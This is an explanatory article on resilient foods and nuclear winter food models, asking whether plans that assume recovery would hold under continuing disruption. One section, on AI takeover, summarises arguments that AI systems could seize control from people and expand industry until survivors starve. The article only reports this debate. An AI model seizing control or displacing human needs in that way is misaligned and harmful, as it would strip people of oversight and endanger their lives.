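# Resilient foods and continuing disruption: do plans for a single catastrophe carry over to a growing AI economy?

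## What are resilient foods, and why does the timing of a disaster matter?

Resilient foods are foods whose production people could scale up quickly if ordinary farming failed. Examples include farmed seaweed and a protein powder made from bacteria that live on natural gas. Researchers began to study such foods in the early 2010s, mainly to prepare for nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The research now also covers volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and the worldwide failure of electricity and industry. In most of these disasters, conditions get much worse, reach a low point and then recover. In some scenarios for advanced AI, however, an automated economy keeps growing, and the land, climate and industry behind the food supply keep getting worse.

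### What counts as a resilient food

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a resilient food. It must reliably feed a significant part of the world's population. Its output must stay high while the catastrophe lasts and resources are short. And its production must grow quickly enough to deliver food before the world's stocks run out, which would take only about six months.

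Governments could extend those months by redirecting crops to people. Livestock eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9 per cent goes into biofuels and other uses besides food and feed. With normal harvests, sending all of this to people would raise the calories available to them by about 70 per cent. After a disaster the harvest shrinks, so there is less to redirect, and new sources of food are needed.

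Seaweed is among the simplest resilient foods to produce. It grows on ropes held in place by buoys and anchors, and a farm needs little else besides boats and a lot of labour. Farmers harvested 35 million tonnes of it (wet weight) in 2019, so the skills exist, though mostly in East and Southeast Asia. Its iodine content limits how much a person can eat unless it is treated first.

Cool-tolerant crops include potatoes, rapeseed and some beans, which can stand temperatures between 0 and 15 °C, and wheat, barley and sugar beet, which also survive frost. If the northern grain belts froze, farmers in and around the tropics could plant these crops instead. They would need shipments of seed, possibly taken from grain stored for food, and training to grow plants they had never handled.

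Single-cell protein, which is food made from microbes, needs no farmland. A factory fills a heated tank with bacteria, methane, ammonia and minerals, and the bacteria multiply. In *Resilient foods*, Jehn (2024) describes the product as a flour-like substance that people could add to bread. The world's entire output of natural gas could in principle yield nearly three times the calories humanity needs. But most of the factories do not exist yet. García Martínez and colleagues cite models in which single-cell protein could meet the world's protein needs within a few years, which is much longer than six months of food stocks would last. Converting existing factories may be faster, so the same review recommends trials at paper mills, where engineers could adapt the equipment to turn wood fibre into sugar.

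### The two disasters behind the plans

An abrupt sunlight reduction scenario is a sudden loss of sunlight that lasts for years. A nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption, or an asteroid or comet impact could throw soot or sulphates into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash them out. Less light then reaches the ground, temperature and rainfall drop, and crops fail. In the most severe nuclear winter simulations that García Martínez and colleagues review, the world loses up to about 90 per cent of its staple crop production in the worst year.

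Global catastrophic infrastructure loss is a worldwide failure of electricity and industry that leaves sunlight and climate unchanged. A solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude could disable the transformers on which power grids depend. A pandemic deadly enough to keep workers away from power stations and ports might also cause such a failure, without damaging any equipment. Farmers would lose synthetic fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. The review estimates that this would reduce yields by 48 per cent for maize, 41 per cent for soybeans, 37 per cent for wheat and 35 per cent for rice.

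The two disasters call for different foods. As Jehn explains, the loss of sunlight cuts the energy that flows into the food system, whereas the loss of infrastructure leaves that energy intact but removes the other inputs. Single-cell protein can be produced without sunlight but not without a working grid. Simple greenhouses, made of a transparent sheet over some scaffolding, need sunlight but hardly any industry. They might also help in a nuclear winter if enough light gets through the plastic. Seaweed suits both disasters, which matters because a full-scale nuclear war could cause both at once.

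In this literature, AI is mainly something that could set off a disaster. García Martínez and colleagues mention large-scale cybercrime, new biological weapons and a higher risk of nuclear war. They don't discuss what part AI might play after the grid has failed or the sky has darkened.

### Where the field came from

In 2011 David Denkenberger, an engineer, read the paper "Fungi and Sustainability", which suggested that fungi would rescue the planet after a worst-case catastrophe and perhaps prepare it for some future intelligent life. He wondered whether people could instead survive by eating the mushrooms. ALLFED's *Our History* traces the field to that question, which led Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce to write *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014). Mushrooms turned out to be a poor staple because they are mostly water, and world production in 2021 contained only about 0.2 per cent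 of the calories humanity needs.

Research on resilient foods has considered speed from the start. In *Feeding everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) estimated how fast production of each food could increase, and concluded that careful planning and global cooperation could maintain humanity and most of the world's biodiversity. Two years later, Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) with Ray Taylor, who had worked on disaster response as a medic in Madagascar. ALLFED has since produced much of the research on the subject.

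The early works used the term "alternative foods", by analogy with alternative energy, for food that gets its energy from something other than the sun, such as gas or wood. ALLFED now prefers "resilient", which it says in *Resilient food solutions* reflects its commitment to strengthening food systems. The newer term also covers foods such as seaweed and potatoes, which fit the old definition badly because they still need sunlight.

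Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) observed in *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes* that most food-security research deals with gradual trends, such as population growth, land degradation, freshwater scarcity, overfishing and a warming climate. They instead studied large, abrupt declines in food supply. One of their examples was a war between India and Pakistan with 100 nuclear weapons, which could cool the planet by about 1 °C for roughly a decade and put some two billion people at risk of starvation.

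### Three shapes of disruption

"Gradual" and "abrupt" describe how a disruption begins, but a food plan depends just as much on how the disruption continues. A household that buys its food at a village shop helps illustrate this.

A temporary shock is a disruption that reaches a worst point and then fades. If snow closes a road for a week, shops run out of food, but the lorries return when the road reopens, and a household needs only a full cupboard to get by until then. A temporary shock can also last for years. A nuclear winter that takes ten years to clear is one example, though getting through it would require far more stored food.

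Now suppose the shop closes for good. This is a lasting step, a disruption that arrives and stays at one level. The food in the cupboard lasts the household a week or two, and by then it needs a permanent arrangement, perhaps a weekly drive to the next town. The emergency is over once that arrangement works, even though the shop never reopens.

A rising disruption keeps getting worse. The shop stays open, but its prices go up every month while the household's income does not. The family switches to cheaper bread, then gives up meat, then lives largely on potatoes, and each change helps only until prices rise further. If prices level off, the family faces something like a lasting step, whose size depends on where prices settle. If they keep rising, whether the family can cope depends on whether it can find new savings as fast as higher prices cancel out the old ones.

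These shapes come from ecology, where researchers call them pulse, press and ramp. Edward Bender, Ted Case and Michael Gilpin supplied the theory of pulses and presses in a 1984 paper on experiments that disturb a community of species either once or continuously. *Disturbance, patchiness, and diversity in streams* (Lake, 2000) applied the idea to rivers and included the ramp. *The evolving legacy of disturbance in stream ecology* (2010) gives the standard examples: a flood is a pulse, sediment that a landslide leaves in a stream is a press, and a prolonged drought is a ramp.

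Stream ecologists needed the extra category because their working definition of a disturbance, a "relatively discrete event in time", suited floods well but droughts badly. Research had followed the definition, and Lake noted that by 2000 the effects of floods were fairly well understood while those of droughts had been largely neglected. A later paper, *Effects of pulse and press drying disturbance on benthic stream communities*, lists all three forms, but its experiment on fish in drying pools still compared only pulse and press.

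Lake also insisted on distinguishing a disturbance from the response to it, since either can take any of the three shapes. One night of frost can kill an orchard, leaving it without fruit for years. Similarly, a country that ate its seed grain and slaughtered its breeding animals during a short famine could stay hungry after the weather returned to normal. Conversely, people who adapt well enough may keep their food supply steady, at least for a while, as conditions deteriorate.

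### Fast change that continues

Nuclear and volcanic winters are temporary shocks, since the particles eventually leave the stratosphere. Infrastructure loss is harder to classify, because its course depends on whether people manage to rebuild. The field also covers disasters that may not fade. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) includes the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. The collapse could eliminate half of the zones where farmers grow wheat and maize, and it looks much more like a lasting step change. The paper defines a global food failure by its rapid onset, a duration of several years and a shortage too large for normal coping mechanisms. This definition doesn't require conditions to recover, and it doesn't treat continued worsening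 as a separate case.

Many of the gradual trends studied in ordinary food-security research keep getting worse. Soil erosion and groundwater depletion are rising disruptions, but they are slow enough that plant breeders, engineers and governments have decades to respond.

Neither body of work covers change that is both fast and continuing, and such change would strain the methods of each. Slow remedies would come too late, while emergency remedies would arrive in time but might not last, because many of them use up things that people cannot soon replace. Baum and colleagues warned that scaling up alternative foods would deplete natural resources extensively, so they wanted large-scale use only in desperate circumstances. Felling a forest to feed people for three years makes sense if the fields can produce crops again in the fourth. García Martínez and colleagues likewise suggest that countries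 prepare a "reverse roadmap" for living without industry, meaning a temporary return to simpler farming, water and energy systems.

This difference matters in arguments about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes a project that started from the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. His team judged that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. Others reply that survivors would face more than an initial attack. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how large numbers of people might die from industrial expansion, the rapid growth of factories, power plants, mines and robots under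 the control of AI systems. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the educational site AISafety.info, argues that a nuclear explosion has a blast radius, whereas an AI's industrial base could keep growing exponentially, doubling much faster than any economy has so far, until it reached the limits of matter and energy in the solar system. Both sides accept that people are resilient, but they disagree about whether the kind of resilience that could carry people through a nuclear winter would be enough if the disruption did not end.

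## What do nuclear winter food models assume about recovery?

Working out how people could eat in a nuclear winter takes three steps. Climate scientists simulate how soot from burning cities would darken and cool the planet, crop scientists estimate what would still grow, and food researchers estimate how many people the harvests, stocks and new foods could feed. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, is the fullest attempt at the last step. It takes its crop losses from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, which built on climate simulations in which the soot falls out of the air and the sunlight comes back. The food model therefore assumes that the climate recovers without human action.

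### From burning cities to failed harvests

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, simulated a war in which 4,400 nuclear weapons explode over American and Russian cities. The fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere within a week in May. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the air rises and carries the soot as high as 80 kilometres. After two weeks it is drifting into the southern hemisphere.

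For the first three years, less than 40 per cent of the usual sunlight reaches the ground. One year after the war, the planet is on average 9.5 °C colder than normal. It is coldest about a year later, because the oceans lose heat slowly. Sunlight returns to normal after about ten years.

Farmland fares worse than the planet as a whole. Rivers and colleagues estimate that by the end of the second year, cropland would be 16 °C cooler and get 68 per cent less rain. Xia and colleagues estimated that world crop production would fall by 89 per cent, with the worst harvests three to four years after the war. If countries stopped trading food and adapted little, about three quarters of the world's people would starve.

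### How soot leaves the stratosphere

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot leaves the stratosphere only as the particles sink or as air currents carry them down. Researchers summarise the process with the formula for exponential decay:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Here M₀ is the amount of soot at the start, M(t) is the amount left after t years, and τ is the lifetime, the time the amount takes to fall to about 37 per cent of what it was. The same fraction of the remaining soot disappears every year. Coupe and colleagues estimated a lifetime of 3.5 years for the 150 million tonnes. By the formula, 55 million tonnes would remain after 3.5 years, 20 million after seven and fewer than 8 million after ten and a half.

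An older simulation of the same war gave a soot lifetime of 4.6 years. It kept the soot particles small and fixed in size, whereas in the newer simulation they stick together, grow and fall faster. Earlier simulations of a much smaller war between India and Pakistan, with 5 million tonnes of soot, also fixed the particle size and gave lifetimes of 6 and 8.4 years. A smaller war would therefore damage the climate less, but the damage might take longer to fade.

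The formula is only an approximation. In the newer simulation, the soot declines in steps during the first few years. It drops quickly in the northern autumn and winter, when air sinks near the pole and the particles get less sun to keep them aloft, then levels off in spring. After the second year, many particles have grown so large that they fall out faster than the formula predicts. With a lifetime of 3.5 years, the formula gives about 9 million tonnes remaining after a decade, but the simulation has less than 2 million left. In the older simulation, 19 million tonnes remain, close to the 17 million the formula gives for that simulation's longer soot lifetime.

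In both simulations, the cities burn only once. If something kept adding soot at a steady rate of S tonnes a year, the amount in the stratosphere would settle at S × τ, where τ is the soot's lifetime in years. With a lifetime of 3.5 years, keeping 150 million tonnes aloft would take about 43 million tonnes of new soot a year. No war would keep supplying that much. But when the source of a disruption does keep running, the decay formula is no reason to expect a recovery.

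### What could delay or disturb the recovery

Temperature recovers more slowly than sunlight, so farmers would still face the cold after the light returned. In Coupe and colleagues' simulation, the global average temperature is still about 6 °C below normal in the sixth year. Sunlight is back to normal by the tenth year, but the planet stays 0.5 to 1 °C colder than before the war for up to 15 years. The oceans take time to warm up again, and the sea ice that spread during the cold years slows the warming further.

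They might also face more ultraviolet light just as the weather improves. Soot heats the stratosphere by more than 100 °C in places, which destroys much of the ozone that normally blocks ultraviolet light. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) traced changes in UV-B, the ultraviolet light mainly responsible for sunburn. After the large war, UV-B first drops by about 90 per cent because the soot blocks sunlight. The soot thins before the ozone recovers, and by the eighth and ninth years UV-B is about 40 per cent above normal. It returns to its usual level around year 15. After the small war, the soot blocks little sunlight, so UV-B rises early and peaks in about the second year.

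Xu and colleagues mainly studied skin cancer and sunburn, and did not determine how much the extra radiation would harm crops. If the harm were serious, farmers would face a second temporary shock while recovering from the first, and the food model does not include this second shock.

Researchers also disagree about how much soot would rise. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, expect much milder effects, but other groups cannot reproduce their calculations because the data and code are hard to obtain. Critics also say the severe estimates rely on pessimistic assumptions. Nobody knows exactly how well modern cities would burn, and published estimates range from no nuclear winter to a certain one.

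Coupe and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. The number of weapons and the choice of targets matter most, followed by how much fuel would burn and how high the smoke would rise. They also treated the smoke as pure soot, although real smoke contains organic compounds that might make the particles fall sooner. Evidence from a 2017 forest fire in British Columbia supports their account. Sunlight heated the smoke, which rose from about 12 kilometres to above 20 within a few weeks, confirming that dark smoke can lift itself into the stratosphere. The fire could not show how much soot a burning city would produce.

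The dispute matters a great deal for deciding how much to spend on preparing for nuclear winter. It matters less for the assumption of recovery, because less soot would make the cold milder or might prevent it, and neither side expects the cold to last indefinitely.

### How the food model works

Rivers and colleagues divide the ten years after the war into 120 months and estimate how much food each source could supply in each of them. They then use linear optimisation, a method for finding the best plan when all the rules are sums and proportions. The best plan, for their purposes, is the one that makes the hungriest month as good as possible. In simplified form, the computer looks for the largest value of z for which, in every month,

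food produced + food taken from stores − feed, biofuel and waste ≥ z × the population's needs

The model assumes that each person needs 2,100 kilocalories a day and that no more food can be taken from storage than is there. The result, z, is the share of caloric needs met in the worst month. A result of 50 per cent means there is enough food to give half the population a full ration and the other half nothing. Further rounds of calculation favour ordinary foods over unfamiliar ones and even out sudden changes in diet.

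If food trade continues, the researchers run the calculation once for the whole world. If trade stops, they run it for each country and average the results, weighted by population. They cap each country at 100 per cent of its food needs, so a surplus in Australia does not offset a shortfall in Japan.

Four of the model's nine adaptations make better use of ordinary food. The first is continued international trade. The second is a package of "simple adaptations" that high prices would probably cause anyway. Food crops stop going into biofuels after six months and into animal feed after twelve, and waste falls from 24–29 per cent of production to 6–10 per cent. The third is rationing, which saves existing stocks, early harvests and preserved meat for the coldest years. Under the fourth, governments allow edible crops to go to livestock or biofuels only once everyone has enough to eat, and farmers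 breed only animals kept for milk.

The remaining five are resilient foods, each with a start-up delay. Farmers begin planting cool-tolerant crops after two months, and harvests improve eight months later. The researchers calculate the improved output by raising a country's remaining fraction of normal output to the power of 0.8. In the coldest year, this raises production from 11 to 17 per cent of normal. The formula gives no increase for a country that can grow nothing.

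Builders start on simple greenhouses after two months and can eventually cover 190 million hectares, about 13 per cent of the world's cropland. In the tropics, the greenhouses would reduce the cooling from 12.5 to 9 °C, which raises yields by an estimated 44 per cent. Construction of seaweed farms starts after one month and adds as much as 63,000 square kilometres a month, though seaweed never makes up more than a tenth of what people eat. After two months, engineers begin converting two thirds of the world's paper mills to make sugar from wood fibre. The rest of the available industrial capacity goes into factories for single-cell protein, which take longer to start producing but make more nutritious food.

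### How many people could the model feed?

The table gives the share of caloric needs met in the worst month. Each row adds to the measures in the rows above it.

| Measures in place | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---:|---:|
| No other adaptations | 15% | – |
| Simple adaptations | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing | 37% | – |
| People before animals and biofuels | 51% | 69% |
| All five resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

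These figures come from the manuscript of the paper, which Rivers and colleagues published in *Global Food Security* in September 2024. The published abstract gives the same overall conclusions. García Martínez and colleagues, citing the published paper, repeat the rise from 15 to 51 per cent. They also report that famine would affect 32 to 85 per cent of people if trade stopped, which matches the 68 and 15 per cent in the table.

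Xia and colleagues got 19 per cent under assumptions similar to those behind the 15 per cent figure. The similar results give some reassurance about the arithmetic, but they cannot confirm that harvests would fall that far, because both studies use the same estimates of crop losses.

Without trade, most of the improvement comes from using ordinary food better, which raises the share from 15 to 51 per cent. Resilient foods add another 17 points, but would add only 11 without rationing. They arrive late, and people depend on stocks to survive until then. In Nigeria, stocks are small and the main harvest comes late in the year, so food runs short in the first six months and resilient foods come too late to help much.

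Trade makes an even larger difference. With normal 2020 harvests and the same conservation measures but no trade, countries could meet only 94 per cent of needs, so some would go short even without a nuclear winter. In the model, trade and all the adaptations together meet everyone's needs with 9 per cent to spare.

It is hard to say how much trade would survive. Several countries restricted food exports during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, early in the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. These were far smaller shocks than a nuclear winter, and Rivers and colleagues expect most food trade to stop unless governments agree beforehand to keep it going.

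Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, point out that previous research assumed trade would either continue as now or stop completely. They instead cut each country's exports in line with its crop losses. In the worst year after a war that produced 37 million tonnes of soot, a quarter of the amount in the large war, most countries would lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports. The main exporters are in the regions that cool most, so trade would shrink even if no government banned it.

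The conservation measures have some historical support. During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands moved from livestock and cash crops to staple foods, and favoured milk over meat. Rationing in Britain improved the diet of its poorest people. But these farmers still had normal sunshine and rain, and they could expect the war to end.

Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best-case response and say that the percentages are probably an upper limit on survival. They leave out deaths from the explosions, further fighting, food riots, migration and economic collapse. They also assume that countries can still trade fertiliser and seed, that solar and wind power continue, and that water pipes do not freeze. The model counts only calories, although a separate study suggests that well-planned diets of resilient foods could cover most other nutritional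 needs.

The model ignores differences within each country, where rising prices could leave poor families hungry even if there were enough food overall. Farmers might also get low yields from crops they had never grown. The 109 per cent figure depends on governments or donors having spent between $30 million and $300 million beforehand on research, trial plants and plans. However, the researchers leave out several sources that could add to the food supply, including new cropland, mushrooms and protein from leaves. They conclude that the world could in principle produce enough food if trade continued, but probably wouldn't if trade broke down.

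### Where the model depends on an end to the shock

Stored food is the clearest example. The researchers estimate that the world's stocks in May hold about twelve months of food before subtracting waste, twice the figure García Martínez and colleagues give, so a lot depends on how much of it people could use. If countries left their usual reserves untouched, the 29 and 37 per cent in the table would fall to 23 and 28 per cent.

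Food stocks of any size help less the longer they have to last. In the scenario with trade and all the adaptations, food is scarcest during the first 53 months. Twelve months of food would cover about 23 per cent of needs over that period, 10 per cent over the full ten years, and 2 per cent over fifty years. Rationing works so well in the model because a few years are much colder than the rest, and people can save their food for them.

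Livestock are also a food store. When farmers stop breeding animals for meat, they save the grain those animals would have eaten and gain meat to preserve for later. The model sets no limit on how long the meat keeps. This is a sensible emergency measure, but it can be done only once, and herds would then have to regrow from whatever animals were left. Dairy herds, by contrast, can live on grass and crop residues and keep producing food for as long as the pastures stay productive.

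The ten-year limit also affects how the model uses stored food. The model calculates how much to take from the stores in the first month using the harvests for all 120 months, and it gives no value to food left over at the end. This does little harm for a nuclear winter, since the model covers the years with the lowest harvests and farming should be well on the way to recovery by the end. If conditions were still getting worse in the tenth year, a plan calculated this way could use up the stores just before the worst shortage.

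Real governments would have to act on forecasts. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) modelled how people would grow, store and buy cereals during a long fall in yields. Prices could rise more than tenfold in several scenarios. Misjudging the size of the fall made people worse off, and underestimating it did more harm than overestimating it. The paper studied errors about the severity of the shock, but errors about its length should matter in much the same way, because people who expect good harvests soon have less reason to save.

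Assuming that the disruption ends on a fixed date can also make the model too cautious. Rivers and colleagues assume that construction of single-cell protein factories stops after month 33, although engineers could keep building. Investors need enough years of production to earn back the high cost of a factory, and one that opened in the fifth year of a nuclear winter might soon have to compete with recovering farms. If farming were not going to recover, investors would have strong reason to keep building. The model may therefore understate what industry could do in a lasting disruption, even while it overstates what food stocks could do.

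Some of the foods suit a particular climate. The researchers chose a single new crop mix by simulating the worst year of the 150-million-tonne winter. Potatoes rise from 1.7 to 14 per cent of the world's food cropland and rapeseed from 2.5 to 7 per cent, with smaller increases for wheat and sugar beet.

The best crops to plant would depend on how severe the nuclear winter was. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, compared wars that produced 16, 47 and 150 million tonnes of soot. Without adaptation, food production from six major crops fell by 23, 53 and 85 per cent in the worst year of each. In mild cooling, the best choice was to plant more rice and maize, which yield many calories but need warmth. In severe cooling, farmers had to switch much of their land to hardier crops such as rapeseed. Choosing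 the right crops could double production in the most severe case, but there would still be widespread famine.

In a nuclear winter, farmers know which way the climate will move. After the coldest point, they can gradually return to their earlier crops, which they already know how to grow. If conditions kept worsening, each crop would suit the fields only for a while, and the next might have to be one that nobody in the region had ever planted.

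The plans also depend heavily on working industry. At the planned speed, seaweed farms would use about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the rate at which factories made it in 2016. Rivers and colleagues think this is possible because the world already makes enough plastic, but someone would have to build the machines that twist it into rope. The simulation used to choose crops assumes 100 kilograms of nitrogen on every hectare, about what Indian farmers applied in 2017. Greenhouses need plastic sheeting, and protein factories need steel, gas and electricity.

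The researchers exclude failures of power grids, transport and communications, though they note that such failures could have massive effects on yields. They also assume that people can direct industry towards food. That is reasonable when governments and companies want their populations to survive, but the model does not include a competing owner who wants the same steel, energy or land for something else. The model also cannot show what would happen if infrastructure failed permanently or farming never recovered.

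Even cooperation between countries depends on the prospect of better years. Rivers and colleagues suggest that a country with spare food might send some abroad early in the disaster in return for supplies later. The trade is attractive if the other country will soon have something to send back. But if both countries expect to grow less food every year, the first has good reason to doubt that it will ever receive anything in return.

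### A store of food with and without an end in sight

A village needs 100 tonnes of grain a year and has 120 tonnes in store. A disaster cuts its harvest to 60 tonnes, so the villagers make up the difference by taking 40 tonnes a year from the store, which lasts three years. The table shows how many tonnes of grain are available to eat if the harvest then recovers, if it stays at 60 tonnes, and if it falls by another 10 tonnes every year.

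| Year | Harvest recovers in year 4 | Harvest stays at 60 tonnes | Harvest keeps falling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

For the first two years, the villagers can't tell from how much they are eating whether the harvest will recover. A full ration is the right choice if it does, and nobody goes hungry. Otherwise, they eat well for three years at most and then face a sudden shortage with no reserves.

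They could ration instead. If the harvest stays at 60 tonnes a year and the store of 120 tonnes has to last T years, they can eat 60 + 120/T tonnes a year. That is 100 tonnes a year if the store has to last three years, 80 if it has to last six and 70 if it has to last twelve. The longer it has to last, the closer their ration gets to the harvest alone.

If the harvest keeps falling, a five-year plan can give them 64 tonnes every year. They take 4 tonnes from the store in the first year, rising to 44 in the fifth, which uses up all 120. No plan could give them more in the worst of those five years. In the sixth year the store is empty and they have only the harvest of 10 tonnes.

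The store can still save the village if it lasts until the villagers have another source of food. Suppose they can set one up within three years, and it yields 40 tonnes a year. If the harvest stays at 60 tonnes, they can then eat normally for as long as both sources last. But if the harvest keeps falling, the store runs out during the third year, and by the fourth the new source would have to supply 70 tonnes rather than 40.

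## Could people be fed if farming never recovered?

After a lasting step, conditions never recover, so stored food can only feed people while they build a permanent replacement. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) calculates whether they would have enough time in the most extreme case, where every crop dies at once and nobody can ever grow one outdoors again. People cannot fish or use wild plants either. The United States has to feed its 332 million people without foreign trade, but the disaster kills nobody directly and leaves factories, pipelines and power stations intact.

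No known threat would do exactly this. Richards chose the United States because it has large food stocks and a broad industrial base, so if it could not replace its farms, probably no country could. People starve if the stored food runs out before its replacement is ready, so the calculation compares how long the food would last with the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build food factories and getting useful output from them.

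### Twenty-two months of food

American food stocks are lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. Richards assumes that people eat an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day, that no edible crops go to animals or biofuel, and that people waste 13 per cent of their food instead of a third. Stored crops would then last 617 days. Stored meat, cheese and other animal products would add 24 days, and slaughtered livestock another 44, for a total of 685 days, or about 22 months.

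Livestock add so little because many of the animals would starve before slaughterhouses could process them. As a rough guess, Richards assumes that workers could save meat from 90 per cent of the chickens, half the pigs and a quarter of the cattle.

The date of the disaster matters far more. If it struck in December, after the harvest, stored crops would last almost 70 months. If people noticed the threat in September and the autumn harvest was unaffected, they could start rationing at once and would have about 100 months of crops in store by December.

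The stores might last longer than 22 months, because Richards leaves out the food in people's homes and the average American adult could lose about 30 kilograms before becoming underweight. But the calculation also assumes that strict rationing starts overnight, and any delay would use up the stores sooner.

### Replacing farms with factories

Richards looked for a food that could supply all of America's calories without requiring more energy or main ingredients than the country already produces. Crops grown under lamps would need about seven times America's electricity output, and greenhouses that filter out diseases would need about 125 per cent of it. Chemists can make edible fat from natural gas, much as German factories made "coal butter" during the Second World War. But the process needs glycerol, which American producers currently get from crops.

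Bacteria that feed on methane did best. Growing enough of them to replace all other food would take about 16 per cent of US natural gas production and 6 per cent of US electricity. For comparison, the Manhattan Project reportedly used about 14 per cent of the country's electricity between 1943 and 1945.

Allowing for waste, Americans would need about 73 million tonnes of the bacterial powder a year. The largest plants that companies have proposed would each make about 100,000 tonnes, so the country would need just over 700 of them. At roughly $750 million each, they would cost $530 billion, or 1.9 per cent of America's yearly economic output. Running them would cost another $130 billion a year.

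For a rich country, time would be harder to find than money. Richards drew up a construction schedule with Synonym Bio, a company that helps finance and develop biological manufacturing. Under normal conditions, the first plant would take almost 50 months to reach full production, and a later one about 42. In an emergency, builders could skip permits, work in shifts and test the equipment less thoroughly. Richards estimates that this could shorten the lead time to 28.8 months for a first plant, or 22.4 months if engineers could learn from an earlier one.

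After a September disaster, a country that had never built such a plant would run out of food more than six months before its new plants reached full production. If people could still fish and turn dead wood into sugar, their food would last about 26 months, which is still not long enough. With experience from an earlier plant, production would start almost exactly when the stores ran out. After a December disaster, even the normal schedule would leave time to spare.

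These figures also assume that 700 plants could be built as fast as one. Richards thinks some of the time savings are unrealistic at that scale. The plants would need spray dryers worth about 16 times what American manufacturers sell in a year, and chillers worth more than 60 times annual sales. They would also need three times as much ammonia as the country makes, though other nitrogen fertilisers could probably make up most of the shortfall.

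Other industries would have to switch to making this equipment. Richards takes some hope from a Ford car-parts factory that produced 50,000 ventilators within five months during the COVID-19 pandemic. That contract was worth $336 million, whereas the dryers alone would cost about $30 billion. In *Resilient foods*, Jehn suggests copying the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, which paid for several solutions at once, knowing that some would fail. This would make the food supply less dependent on a single technology, but the projects might compete for the same engineers and steel.

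### Living on bacteria

Companies currently sell the bacteria mainly as feed for fish and livestock, and people could not stay healthy on that product alone. A full day's ration would contain about 380 grams of protein, roughly double what Richards estimates a slim adult could tolerate, and 49 milligrams of copper, about five times the recommended limit. It would provide at best a third of the vitamin A people need, an even smaller share of the vitamin E, and apparently no vitamin C. It would also provide very little of the omega-3 and omega-6 fatty acids that the body cannot make.

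Some of these problems look manageable. Factories already synthesise vitamin C, and the sugar in American stores could supply the raw material for about 40 years. Some other methane-eating bacteria contain far less copper, and some produce large amounts of the pigments that the body turns into vitamin A. Heat treatment can remove the excess DNA and RNA that would otherwise put people at risk of gout and kidney stones.

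The fatty acids are harder to replace. Stored soybeans and soybean oil contain about a year's supply of omega-6 but only six weeks' supply of omega-3. After that, people might have to grow duckweed, a small floating plant, in sealed transparent tubes. Richards calls the nutritional findings "essentially theoretical", since no population has eaten such a diet. Even if factories produced enough calories in time, people might still lack essential nutrients.

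### How long could the factories keep going?

Once the factories were running and the diet was adequate, the permanent loss of farming would matter much less. Richards estimates that US natural gas reserves could sustain the present population for over five centuries. The reserves would last that long only if people used the gas for nothing but food, which would take 16 per cent of current gas production. If total gas use stayed at today's level, they would last about 80 years.

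Even 80 years would give engineers a long time to find a substitute. Related bacteria, for instance, can live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Making enough hydrogen with electricity would take about 41 per cent of what American power stations now generate, and the United States would have to capture more than twice as much carbon dioxide as it does today.

So the most dangerous period for the United States would be the first two years. Most other countries would have much less time. By one measure, the United States has 18 months of stored food, China 20 and Indonesia 21. Brazil has only six months, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh four each, and Nigeria three. Without imports, people in those five countries would run out of food long before even a factory built in a hurry could open.

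### Farming without industry

Everything in this plan depends on working industry. Global catastrophic infrastructure loss would take away that industry but leave the sunlight and the fields. The loss might last a long time, because manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to make a large power transformer even when they have electricity. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much farmers could still grow.

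They divided the world's cropland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator and compared the yields in each with the inputs that farmers use there. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

ln(expected yield) = a + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + effects of climate and soil

The researchers estimated the numbers a and b from the data. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, taking away an input lowers the yield by a percentage, not by a fixed number of tonnes. Cutting irrigation from the highest level in the data to the lowest, for example, reduces maize yields by 40 per cent. Doing the same with nitrogen reduces wheat yields by 45 per cent.

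The researchers then lowered the inputs to match a world without industry. In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their machines, but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, and electric pumps stop working. From the second year on, they have only working cattle, manure, and irrigation that needs no power. The table shows how far average yields would fall.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
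|---|---:|---:|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
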